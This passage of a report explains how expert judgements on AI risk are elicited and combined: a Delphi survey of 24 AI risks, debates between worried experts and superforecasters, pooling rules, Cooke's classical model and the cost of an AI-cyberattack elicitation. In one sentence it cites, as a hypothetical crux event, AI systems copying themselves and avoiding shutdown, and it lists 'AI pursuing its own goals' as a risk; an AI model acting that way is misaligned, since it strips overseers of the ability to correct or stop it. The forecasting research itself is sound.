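The top level covers harms as different as human extinction, the worldwide collapse of democracy and a loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion during testing but left the level below unchanged. They raised it because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage every year. They acknowledge that the kinds of harm at each level may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on whichever was easiest to picture.

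Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their current practices without adding measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately gave no more detail, because they thought a figure such as a share of national income would influence the answers but mean little to anyone. As a result, one expert may have imagined voluntary guidelines and another strict licensing.

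These are some of the average probabilities of catastrophic harm:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed above 5%. Average severity on the five-point scale fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk.

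The figures fell most for risks that started high. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, or the figures may simply have had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate these explanations. A government therefore can't use the differences to choose which risk to spend money on.

### What the experts agreed about

Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus rule to ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for addressing it. They did not apply it to these probabilities, because a rule for single ratings does not suit answers spread over five levels. An item counted as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and enough of them were exactly on it. The required share on the median is more than 60% in the methods section but more than 50% in the supplementary material.

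The experts judged AI users and the affected public to be the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies to be the most responsible. Agreement was most common at the extremes. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met the rule for agreement, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The rule may account for some of this difference. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the experts must have answered 5, which meets or nearly meets the required share. A median of 3 does not guarantee this, although the other part of the rule is easier to meet in the middle of the scale.

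The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, the top of the severity scale. An average can hide this disagreement. If four-fifths of a panel gave 5% and the rest gave 85%, the average would be 21%, about the same as the study's average for dangerous capabilities. The study's 95% interval for that risk, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes how much the panel's average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed.

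Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They use 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and note that small changes to the scale could push a risk across it. They also acknowledge that their panellists specialised in AI risk and had no record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that each expert rated the risks closest to their own work. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but the tournaments counted only events that killed about 800 million people. Their estimates differ from the panel's because of this definition as well as who made them.

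### The chance of at least one catastrophe

One way to test the figures is to ask what they imply together. If each of the 24 risks had exactly a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

Using the higher figures for the five risks that stayed above 10% raises this to about 80%. Under business as usual, with 18 risks at 10% and six at 5%, it would be 89%. Few people who work on AI seem nearly that confident of a catastrophe by 2030, so either the risks overlap a great deal or many of the individual figures are too high.

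The risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues say that the same event can belong under two headings. If an AI system helps somebody make a biological weapon, for example, that falls under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Other risks share a cause. Competition between developers causes harm by encouraging them to release unsafe systems, so most of that harm would also appear under another heading. If all 24 entries described the same event, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be only 5%.

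The truth is probably in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI development goes badly in general. If it does, each risk has a 41% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it doesn't, each has a 1% chance. Each risk still has an overall chance of 5%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now 29% instead of 71%. Catastrophes in this example tend to come several at once.

Saeri and colleagues did not assess the joint probability of the risks, and they warn readers not to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe from the separate figures. However, the separate figures are hard to interpret without a joint estimate. The experts had little opportunity to notice a problem, because on average they claimed expertise in only eight or nine of the 24 risks, so most never saw what a full set of their own answers would imply. Organisers could also ask every expert for the chance of any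 AI catastrophe, then ask those whose answers are inconsistent to reconsider.

### Who stayed and who changed their minds

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Losing the others matters if their views differed from those of the experts who stayed. Suppose those who left would have rated a risk at 10% on average, and those who stayed rated it at 24%. The full panel's average would be 21%, so leaving out the dropouts would raise it by three points without anyone changing their mind. Dropout could also lower the average, because although people who think a risk is exaggerated may be more likely to tire of answering questions about it, some of the most worried experts may be the busiest.

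The total of 272 also overstates how many people judged each risk. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems. If a fifth of those 34 people left, 27 would remain, and one or two extreme answers could noticeably move the average.

Between rounds, Saeri and colleagues sent the experts charts of the group's answers, along with the written comments and a summary of them. In the third round, the summaries for severity questions were AI-generated. This saves time, but anyone who reads only the summary relies on a language model to identify the important arguments.

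The survey also filled in each expert's earlier answers, which made later rounds less tiring and probably kept more people in the study. But this made keeping an answer easier than changing it, so an unchanged answer could mean that the expert had considered and rejected the other arguments, or that they had clicked through without reconsidering. The charts instead encourage experts to move their answers towards the middle of the group. To measure the effect of the rounds, researchers would have to compare the same people's first and last answers, ideally with a control group that answered again without seeing any feedback.

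### Specialists against superforecasters

Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, might resolve disagreements that the Delphi method could not. Others have already tried this for AI, and it changed few people's minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose estimates of extinction risk appeared earlier, was meant to test whether people could change one another's minds. The tournament report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), describes how 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters worked in stages from June to October. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams, and finally showed each mixed team the forecasts and arguments of another. Participants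 could earn money for persuading others as well as for forecasting well.

The specialists and superforecasters exchanged millions of words, but few of them changed their minds. At the end, the median specialist still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

This is puzzling, because people who respect each other's judgement should move closer on learning that they disagree, even before hearing any arguments. One explanation is that neither side thought the other's skills were relevant. Neither side could point to results either, because nobody will know the answer until 2100 and the tournament's short-term questions had not yet been scored.

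The institute then brought together a smaller group for about eight weeks in 2023, made up of eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the project in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Participants spent dozens of hours each reading, talking and looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's mind. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In percentage points the gap narrowed by a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group moved. On a log-odds scale, which gives more weight to proportionate changes in small probabilities, it narrowed by only about 8%.

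Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement was not simply a failure to listen. Nor did the two groups differ mainly in what they expected to happen soon. The researchers looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together, such as an evaluator finding that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but even the most effective of these would have closed only a small part of the gap.

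The groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. When asked about the chance that AI would cause extinction or other severe harm in the next thousand years, the worried group gave a median of about 40% and the sceptics about 30%. The disagreement was therefore more about how soon AI would far surpass people and how hard it would be to kill everyone than about whether AI could ever do great harm.

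The disagreement came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and gave such arguments more weight. Neither starting point is a fact that someone can look up, unlike the number of starfish on a reef, so more rounds of the same discussion would probably not have helped much.

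Organisers who expect this kind of disagreement could ask about the assumptions directly, for example by having each expert estimate the chance of catastrophe if AI far surpasses people by 2040 and the chance if it does not. Readers could then see which assumption accounts for the gap and judge how plausible it is. A single average is much less informative. The average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, which is half the typical worried participant's estimate and more than 80 times the typical sceptic's.

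## Combining many judgements into one

Pooling rules are formulas that combine several experts' probabilities into one. Averaging is one such rule. Another common one, the geometric mean of odds, combines 20% and 0.12% into 1.7%. Morgan often prefers not to pool at all, but an analyst who does must choose a rule, and for rare disasters the rules can give very different answers.

### Four pooling rules

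The simplest rule is to average the probabilities. For n experts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

If the experts have given whole distributions, the analyst averages their probabilities for every possible value. When one engineer sees a 30% chance that solar modules will cost less than 40 cents a watt and another sees a 10% chance, the pooled chance is 20%.

Averaging makes sense when the experts hold rival theories and the analyst can't tell who is right. If each of five experts has a one-in-five chance of holding the right theory, the chance of an event is the average of the probabilities they give it. Verdolini and colleagues cite a review that found the simple average performs well and is more robust than more complicated formulas.

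The median is the middle answer. It makes sense when some answers may be mistakes, like the wildly high starfish estimate in the last section, but it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle.

The third rule multiplies the experts' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and p = o / (1 + o)

The geometric mean of odds treats the step from 1% to 0.1% as about the same size as the step from 1% to 10%, since each changes the odds by a factor of about ten. It suits experts who share a theory but make random errors that raise or lower their odds by some factor.

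The fourth rule, the average of quantiles, works only for quantities such as costs. (A quantile is the same thing as a percentile.) The analyst averages the experts' 5th percentiles, then their medians, then their 95th percentiles. If Qᵢ(u) is the value that expert i gives for percentile u,

Q(u) = (Q₁(u) + Q₂(u) + … + Qₙ(u)) / n

Suppose two engineers each draw a bell curve for the cost of a module. One has a 90% range of 30 to 50 cents and the other 50 to 70. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 40 to 60 cents, while averaging their probabilities gives about 32 to 68. The first range is no wider than either engineer's own, although their disagreement suggests that at least one of them is too confident. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a starker example, in which experts' ranges of 0 to 1 and 10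 to 11 average to 5 to 6, a range that neither expert considers likely.

Averaging quantiles would be reasonable if the experts' ranges were wide enough and the experts differed only through random error, but the ranges are usually too narrow. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, tested the method on 33 studies that included questions with known answers, and a standard statistical test rejected the pooled ranges as inaccurate in 18. Some forecasting researchers still recommend the method, and other people use it by mistake when they mean to average distributions.

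### Five estimates of one catastrophe

The regulator in the last section was worried about a cyberattack that would cost $10 billion. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of that attack at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Suppose also that five solar engineers estimate the cost of electricity in 2030 at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Pooling rule | Chance of the attack | Cost of solar power |
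|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.2% | 6.2 cents |
| Median | 1% | 6 cents |
| Geometric mean (of odds for the attack, of costs for solar) | 0.7% | 6.0 cents |

The choice of rule changes the answer for solar power by about 4%, which would rarely affect a decision, but it changes the answer for the attack by a factor of eight. Requiring safeguards was the regulator's cheapest policy when the yearly chance of an attack was between 2.5% and 65%, and doing nothing was cheapest below that. With the same evidence, the regulator would therefore require safeguards after averaging but do nothing after using either of the other rules.

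The solar estimates differ by a factor of about two and the attack estimates by a factor of 2,000. With a spread that large, the average depends mostly on the highest answer. The 20% estimate accounts for more than three-quarters of the average, and if that expert had said 40%, the average would have risen to 9.2%. The geometric mean of odds would have risen only from 0.7% to 0.8%.

The geometric mean is sensitive to very low estimates. If the most sceptical expert had said one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, it would have fallen from 0.7% to 0.3%, while the average would hardly have changed. This is a serious drawback for AI risk, because people's estimates of very small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked, as the public's estimates of extinction showed. If even one expert answers 0%, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the others answer.

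The median depends on who stays on the panel. It rises to 3% if the most sceptical expert drops out and falls to 0.55% if the most worried one does.

The geometric mean of odds does have the attractive property of giving the same result whether the analyst pools the experts' answers before or after they revise them in light of new evidence. Suppose the experts learn something that is four times as likely if the attack is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each of them should multiply their odds by four. The geometric mean is then about 2.6% either way, while the average is 18.1% if the analyst pools first and 14.3% if the experts revise first. But a defender of averaging can reply that the news should also increase the analyst's trust in the experts who expected it, and allowing for that raises the 14.3% to 18.1%.

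For a decision about a disaster, averaging has the stronger case when the experts hold rival theories, as the worried group and the sceptics did in the debates about AI risk. To accept 0.7%, the regulator must believe that the expert who said 20% has at most about a 3% chance of being right, since a larger chance would by itself push the total above 0.7%. That may be sensible if the expert is a crank, but the regulator needs a reason to believe it. However, averaging also lets a single panellist with an extreme view change the result a great deal.

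For questions that resolve often, analysts could choose a rule for combining forecasts by testing each rule on old forecasts and seeing which came closest. They can't do this for AI catastrophes, but they can still publish the result under several rules and explain which one they used. They can also try to assess how much to trust each expert.

### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, a method that weights experts by how well they perform on a test. The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts do not know. The experts answer these along with the study's main questions, usually by giving 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

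The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert's percentiles are accurate, 5% of true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th, and 5% above that. Write these expected shares as p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) and the shares that actually occur as s. The distance between them is

I(s,p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

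where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin counts as zero. With N seed questions, the calibration score is

C = 1 − F(2N × I(s,p))

where F is the chi-square distribution function with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. The score is roughly the probability that an expert whose percentiles were accurate would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Suppose Maria and Tom each answer ten seed questions.

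| | Below 5th percentile | 5th percentile to median | Median to 95th percentile | Above 95th percentile | 2N × I(s,p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | | |
| Maria | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Tom | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

Nine of the ten true values fell inside Maria's 90% ranges, and only four fell inside Tom's. An accurate expert would do as badly as Tom only about twice in a thousand tests.

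The score also detects bias. If all ten true values fell inside Tom's ranges but above his medians, he would score about 0.001, because his guesses would be consistently too low. But with so few questions, the scores are crude. The highest possible score on ten questions is about 0.83, for an expert with one miss on each side. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true values, five above the medians and five below, would score 0.55.

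Experts could get a good calibration score with very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of this interval that the expert's bin k takes up, the information on that question is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

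and the expert's score is the average over all the seed questions. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100. An expert with percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 gets 0.55, and one with 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.15. Halving the range roughly doubles the score.

The analyst then multiplies the two scores, setting the weight to zero for any expert whose calibration score C is below a cut-off α:

weight ∝ C × information, if C ≥ α, and otherwise 0

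The analyst scales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' distributions. To choose α, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the value whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information.

If Maria's information score is 0.55 and Tom's is 1.15, Maria's product is 0.376 and Tom's is 0.002, so Maria gets 99.5% of the weight even without a cut-off. Cooke designed the model this way so that experts can't make up for inaccurate ranges by making them narrow. Calibration scores often differ between experts by factors of hundreds or thousands, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of a few.

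The pooling method can make a large difference. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, described by Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true figure was 200, and the average of the experts' medians was 533. Cooke reports in the magazine Resources that averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights gave a median of 286 and a 90% range of 1 to 4,769, while weighting them by performance gave a median of 230 and a range of 60 to 350.

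This question was one of those used to set the weights, so it makes them look better than they are. The gain from asking for whole distributions does not depend on the weights. Across 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.46 times as large as the error from averaging their distributions equally and taking the median of the result. Asking experts for ranges therefore helps even when only a single best estimate is needed.

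### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

In early results, performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes this comparison for testing the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, and with the same scoring formula, which gave performance weights an unfair advantage.

A fairer test sets the weights using some of the seed questions and scores the pool on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and trying every possible split. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that one-sided would occur about one time in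 a thousand. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights scored higher in 42.

The advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, they were slightly worse calibrated than equal weights, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54, but about twice as informative. A decision-maker who mainly fears an extreme outcome falling outside the range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

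Performance weights help only if some experts are better than others, not just luckier. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study, so that the shuffled "experts" differed only by chance. The real experts' average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if they too differed only by chance. They estimate that chance could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies, and weighting gains little in those panels.

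*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses the classical model to pool answers from several language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the language models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were included.

Cooke invented the method and co-wrote most of the favourable studies, so the less favourable results deserve attention. Colson and Cooke review several of them. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Two other researchers used the same approach on 40 studies and found no significant difference.

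Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, giving a coin as an example. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and the other says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the pooled chance of heads is 50%. If one tail is removed from the record, the expert who favoured heads looks four times as credible, and the pooled chance of heads rises to 68%. The test then scores this pool on the missing tail, to which it gives only 32%. Whichever toss is removed, the weights shift away from the expert who gave it the higher chance. This is a fair objection to those tests, though it doesn't show that performance weights would have done better in a fairer test.

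In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) also asks whether the scheme rewards experts for honesty on each question. The calibration score depends only on totals, so an expert who suspects that some of their ranges were too narrow might make others too wide to compensate. Cooke replies that, over many questions, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they believe. He also argues against scoring each question separately and adding up the scores, because someone who says that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads would then get the same total after 50 heads and 50 tails as after 100 heads.

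The weights can also be unstable, a problem that equal weights avoid. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using every possible set of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. The evidence therefore supports the method in general more strongly than it supports any particular set of weights. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (Bolger and Rowe, 2014) criticises weighting experts, partly because the weights are themselves uncertain, according to the summary in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020).

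Performance weights also did less well when the organisers could not run the study as carefully. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) describes a World Health Organization study of food poisoning in which 72 experts worked remotely in five languages, without face-to-face interviews. Only four had a calibration score above 0.05. Even on the questions used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in only 69% of 112 overlapping panels, compared with 97% in more carefully run studies.

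### When two people hold 93% of the weight

In 2022, Bui, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues asked Dutch surgeons how likely 16 hypothetical frail patients were to die within 30 days of a hip operation (*Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, 2024). Nine of the participants also completed 14 seed questions about death rates among real patients. Only two, both surgical residents still in training, had calibration scores above 0.05. They scored 0.53 and 0.32, and together received 93% of the weight.

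The pooled estimates therefore came almost entirely from two people. For every patient, performance weights gave a lower risk of death than equal weights. The highest pooled risk was 50.8% with performance weights and 62.7% with equal weights. Bui and colleagues suspect that both are too low for the frailest patients.

They blame the seed questions, in which the true death rates were between 3.9% and 33.2%, so the test covered patients who were healthier than many of the hypothetical ones. The two residents had shown they understood the risks for ordinary hip patients, but the study then relied on them for patients who were already close to death. Cooke (2008) routinely removes seed questions and experts one at a time and recalculates the pool. Doing so here would show how much the estimates depend on each resident, but not what either of them knew about the frailest patients.

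### Seed questions for energy

Few energy studies have used seed questions, mainly because the outcomes that matter are decades away. An analyst who asked in 2010 about the cost of nuclear power in 2030 would have to wait 20 years to score the answers, by which time the research budget would be spent. Verdolini and colleagues accept that using seed questions can improve considerably on a simple average, but they note that finding suitable ones for long-term predictions is not straightforward.

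An expert can do well on a seed question about the near future, such as the average price of inverters next year, by knowing this year's price and expecting little change. That is not much help in forecasting 2050. Questions about the past are even less suitable, because a specialist may remember the answers. Ten seed questions also give each expert 30 more numbers to estimate, in a questionnaire that may already be too long.

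Seed questions would have been easier to write for some parts of the problem than for others. An engineer's estimates of next year's module efficiency are a reasonable test of how well the engineer understands modules but a poor test of their ability to foresee breakthroughs, which are often what a research ministry is paying for.

### Seed questions for AI

Many questions about AI resolve within months, which makes it easier to weight experts by their accuracy. In January, a panel could answer its long-term questions and also forecast ten benchmark results for the end of March. The organisers could then work out the weights in April, though doing this well is difficult.

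One new model can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Suppose an expert forecasts ten benchmark results, and a laboratory then releases an unexpectedly strong model in February. Four of the results land above the expert's 95th percentile, and the other six split evenly around the median. The expert's calibration score would be 0.008, which would probably mean a weight of zero, yet the expert's only mistake may have been underestimating that model. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that the standard score penalises well-calibrated experts when seed questions share a cause. In some of his simulations it rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. He also examined three real studies in the social sciences and estimated that their 18 to 21 seed questions contained only as much information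 as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Adding more benchmarks doesn't help much. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, the whole set is worth at most about 15 independent questions, however many it contains. Organisers should instead spread the questions over several quarters and several subjects, such as the price of computing power, the number of companies using AI agents and the number of security flaws that software vendors report.

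Laboratory staff who already know the next model's scores can give narrow, accurate ranges for them, and would earn a very high weight for having access instead of judgement. If the analyst applies that weight to questions about harm, these staff, who have the largest financial stake in a low answer, could dominate the result. Seed questions on matters that laboratories don't learn about early would reduce this risk, as would separate weights for each subject.

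The classical model is also designed for quantities, while many of the most important questions about AI concern whether a single event will happen. Ten seed questions can reveal that an expert's ranges are too narrow, but checking whether a 1% estimate should have been 0.1% would take hundreds of rare events. Even if an expert correctly gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, there is about a 5% chance that none of them happens. In practice, an analyst would have to test the experts on quantities and use the resulting weights for probabilities, as Bui and colleagues did.

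Such weights could easily change a decision. If the expert who put the chance of the cyberattack at 20% did badly on the seed questions and got no weight, the equally weighted average of the other four would be 1.5%, and the regulator would no longer require safeguards. Ten questions about benchmark scores seem a weak basis for changing that decision. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst might fall back on equal weights if performance weights fail the test on held-out questions. An AI panel should at least publish the results from both weightings.

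### From short questions to long ones

Using performance weights for long-term AI forecasts assumes that people who answer short-term questions well will also answer long-term ones well. The validation studies do not establish this, because they test experts on other seed questions of the same kind, usually from the same interview.

Part of the skill probably carries over to long-range forecasts. Tom's ranges on the ten seed questions were much too narrow, and there is no obvious reason he would be more cautious about 2050. But Maria may have done well because she follows the news closely and adjusts the latest figure a little. A forecast for 2050 depends much more on having the right theory of where AI is going, and ten questions about next quarter are weak evidence of whether she has one.

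If so, seed questions are better for identifying experts to distrust than experts to trust. The shuffling experiment offers some support, since Cooke and colleagues found that random shuffling reproduced the very low scores in real panels less easily than the very high ones. An analyst could therefore use seed questions mainly to remove or retrain the worst-calibrated experts, and weight the rest equally. This loses some of the full model's extra precision but avoids giving nearly all the weight to two people.

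An existing study could test the assumption directly. For *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* (2019), Colson, Megiddo and colleagues interviewed specialists in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom in 2016 about how often bacteria would resist common antibiotics in 2018, 2021 and 2026. They weighted the specialists by how well they answered ten seed questions based on European surveillance data. The forecasts concerned the same kind of quantity, and the surveillance network regularly publishes new figures. Once the 2026 figures are out, researchers can check whether the specialists who did best on the seed questions also gave the best forecasts two, five and ten years ahead.

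## What elicitation costs and how to spend a limited budget

The main cost of a careful elicitation is usually the experts' time, which an analyst can estimate before inviting anyone:

hours of expert time = experts × quantities × conditions × rounds × minutes per answer ÷ 60

Conditions are the assumptions under which experts estimate the same quantity more than once, such as three research budgets or five levels of AI ability. Because experts estimate each quantity under every condition, adding a fourth research budget to a solar study that already uses three makes the questionnaire a third longer. The analyst also has to account for the work of recruiting the experts, preparing background material and running any discussion.

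### How one scenario came to need 900 answers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by SaferAI and colleagues, shows how quickly the total grows. To estimate the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, the researchers wrote nine scenarios, each pairing a type of attacker with a type of victim. The attackers ranged from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to the best-equipped government agencies. In every scenario, the damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss when it does. The chance of success breaks down further into stages that an attacker must complete.

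For each factor, the researchers first set a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help, using official statistics, company reports and past cases. The experts then estimated how each factor would change with AI, so the researchers needed a way to describe AI systems that did not exist yet.

The researchers used benchmark tasks as a scale. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and the fastest human team's time on each gives a rough measure of its difficulty. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws and no such measure, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks by difficulty in four ways and then merged the rankings. They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark and linked each factor to one benchmark. The experts then answered questions of the form "If this were the hardest task an AI model could solve, what would this factor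 be?" Murray and colleagues, who describe the method, define the hardest task as one that the AI solves more than nine times out of ten, while it usually fails at anything harder.

The scenario that human experts estimated has ten factors. With five levels of AI ability, each expert makes 50 estimates, so the panel of nine makes 450 in one round and 900 in two. If each estimate takes ten minutes, including the written reasons, the panel spends 150 hours on one scenario. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts specialists' fees at several hundred dollars an hour. At $300 an hour, the panel would cost $45,000, not including the organisers' time.

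The shortage of experts was a bigger constraint than money. The researchers approached 43 security experts to recruit nine. At that rate, separate panels for all nine scenarios would need 81 experts and almost 400 invitations. Murray and colleagues report that one scenario takes up to a month of part-time work, so using the same nine experts for every scenario could take each of them up to nine months. The human panel estimated one scenario, and language models estimated the other eight.

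The researchers had already reduced the experts' workload in several ways. They did not ask about any stage that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. Even perfect AI could raise an 85% chance only to 100%, which multiplies the overall chance of success by less than 1.2, whereas a stage at 10% could in principle become ten times as likely. They also linked each factor to a single benchmark. Using two benchmarks with five levels each would create 25 combinations, and each expert would have to make 250 estimates instead of 50.

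### What the panel found

If an AI model could solve the hardest of the five tasks, the median human expert expected 30 attackers instead of the baseline 10, each making 400 attempts a year instead of 200. The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and sums of money than about probabilities, and disagreement about those quantities grew with task difficulty. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

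The questionnaire also seemed to be too long. One expert gave the same answer at all five levels for one factor. Another gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without taking it into account. The experts left 13% of the spaces for their reasons blank, according to a later analysis by Lorenz and Fritz.

The AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateurs sending fraudulent emails. AI good enough to solve every task in the benchmarks raised expected damage further. None of the four main factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and most of the figures come from simulated experts with known flaws.

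### Fifty small questions or one large one

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the project, suspected that the detail was wasted and that security experts would do better if the researchers showed them what an AI model can do and asked them to estimate the yearly damage. Jakub Krys, who worked on the project, replied that the experts in its workshops had preferred narrower questions.

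Experts' preference for narrow questions is weak evidence that such questions get more accurate answers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that when a problem is broken down, experts estimating a narrow part may each imagine a different way for it to happen, so the parts may not fit together into a coherent attack. An expert who estimates the whole can allow for routes that the model leaves out, but a single figure for yearly damage doesn't show which stage to defend.

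Asking experts to estimate the whole risk directly is cheaper. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, then the same chance if AI models reached certain abilities. The median specialist's answer rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. With so few questions, the organisers could afford a panel more than seven times as large as the cyber project's.

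Organisers who prefer the detailed approach can still ask for the total at each of the five levels. This adds five estimates to the 50 and shows whether an expert's detailed estimates add up to a total the expert believes. If the detailed estimates imply $20 billion of damage but the expert's direct answer is $1 billion, the discussion should start with that discrepancy.

### Cheaper designs

Using fewer experts often loses less information than one might expect. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, nine experts provide as much information as 2.6 independent ones, and five provide as much as 2.3. Cutting the panel from nine to five therefore means collecting 44% fewer answers but losing only about 14% of the precision. Five experts from different backgrounds, with a correlation of 0.1, would be equivalent to 3.6 independent experts, more than the original nine. But when only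 one invitation in five succeeds, organisers have little choice over who takes part, and a panel of five gives a poor picture of how opinion in a field divides.

Online forms save the interviewer's time and travel, but in the energy studies, experts who used them gave narrower ranges. As a compromise, the cyber project had experts fill in their answers at home over several weeks and then meet online, where superforecasters questioned their reasoning. Organisers with less money could interview each expert for an hour about the three most important quantities and use a form for the rest.

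Organisers could also split the questions so that each expert answers half of them. Murray and colleagues decided against this because experts who have estimated one factor find it easier to estimate the others. Splitting would also affect the simulation. Each run draws every factor from the same expert, which keeps a pessimistic expert's estimates together across the stages. Combining different experts' estimates in one run distorts the result in the same way as averaging the estimates for each step, which Morgan warns against. In the earlier example of a five-step attack, averaging reduced the chance of success from 1.6% to 0.24%.

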